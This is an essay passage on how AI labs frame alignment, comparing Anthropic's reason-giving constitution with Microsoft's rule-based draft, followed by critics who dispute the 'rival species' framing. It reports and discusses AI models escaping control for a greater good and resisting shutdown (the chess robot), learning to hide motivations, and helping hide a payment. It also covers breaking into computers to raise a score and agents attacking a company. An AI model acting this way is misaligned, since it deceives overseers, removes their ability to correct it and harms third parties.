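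Another worry about Anthropic's approach, which doesn't depend on AI being conscious, is that a model with long-term values could decide to escape human control for the greater good. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* describes this worry, along with the view that a model that only follows the day's instructions would have no greater good to pursue. The commenter doubts that the difference is so large, because users will give obedient models long-term goals too. A model told to grow a business over the next five years has a reason to stay switched on, even though the goal came from a user.

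In its constitution, written before Microsoft's draft appeared, Anthropic explains why it distrusts relying on rules. Rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour much more widely. Anthropic gives the example of a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, which might conclude that it is the kind of thing that protects itself instead of helping the person it is talking to. By the same reasoning, a model trained to deny having any motivations might learn to hide any it has.

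Obedience can also be dangerous. In one simulation, models helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment. Microsoft would limit this danger with absolute prohibitions on things such as weapons that could cause mass harm, but it can't write a prohibition for every bad request.

Microsoft's language also suggests rivalry. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Suleyman said that AI should be "subservient to humans" and keep people "at the top of the food chain". People don't need to defend their place in the food chain against a tool, so the phrase implies that AI is a potential rival. If models learn what AI is like from what people write about it, they will learn from these statements too.

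No experiment yet shows which approach is safer. Microsoft had not trained any model on its code when it published the draft, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Microsoft plans to test 15 kinds of behaviour, including whether a model told to stop transferring files does so and leaves the completed transfers in place. The results from *Alignment Pretraining* slightly favour giving reasons, as Anthropic does, because the successful documents explained why the AI had rejected the bad action. But the main experiment didn't compare them with documents that gave no reasons.

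### Who disappears from the story?

Some critics think describing AI as a rival is a mistake that does harm even if no AI ever acts on it. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, Ted Chiang wrote that Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world in strawberry fields already describes a company that pursues growth whatever the effect on everyone else. In *The New Yorker* in 2023, he compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, which managers can blame for decisions they wanted to make anyway. Saying that AI took workers' jobs has the same effect, since it leaves out the manager who dismissed them.

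The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a similar objection. In a 2021 paper, they and their co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, Bender, Gebru and two of those co-authors replied that it distracted from harm already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wrote that these harms result from the actions of people and corporations, and asked for laws requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems and to answer for the results.

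The Hugging Face case illustrates their point. "AI agents attacked a company" is true, but it leaves out the facts that suggest who should pay for the damage: OpenAI built the agents, gave some of them impossible tasks by mistake and failed to keep them apart.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet. Electricity changed nearly everything, but it took decades because factories had to reorganise before they could make good use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much the same of AI. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. An AI that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone put it in charge of large ones. People can also limit its permissions, audit what it does and make it stop automatically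 when something goes wrong. They argue that treating AI as a coming superintelligence encourages governments to restrict it to a few companies, which would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope with accidents.

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject the idea of a rival mind. They describe large models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. Gopnik, a psychologist, has compared asking whether a language model is intelligent to asking whether a university library is. A library has no goals of its own, but libraries and printing presses have still changed who holds power.

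These are good reasons not to call AI a species, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on AI being one. Omohundro's chess robot isn't part of a species, doesn't hate anyone and may not feel anything, yet it still has a reason to resist being switched off. Even a system that is "internally hollow", as Suleyman describes today's AIs, can break into a computer to raise its score.

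The comparison with a library fits a model that only answers questions, but not once a company turns the same model into an agent that pursues a goal for days. The agent may still be made out of human culture, and its plans may still imitate human plans, but those plans can have the same effects as a person's.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to answer in this way, because they do not deny that an AI could have a reason to resist. They claim that people can keep it from getting the power to do so. OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents was the kind of precaution they recommend, and it failed. But people found out what had happened and could improve the precautions, as they do after accidents with other technologies. Learning from accidents this way works as long as people can recover from them.

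The reply from instrumental convergence also does not answer Chiang, Bender and Gebru's complaint. If an AI is dangerous because of its goal and its access to other computers, somebody trained it towards that goal, however imperfectly, and somebody gave it that access or failed to prevent it. A warning about AI can name those people, and it is just as strong without describing AI as a silicon species.
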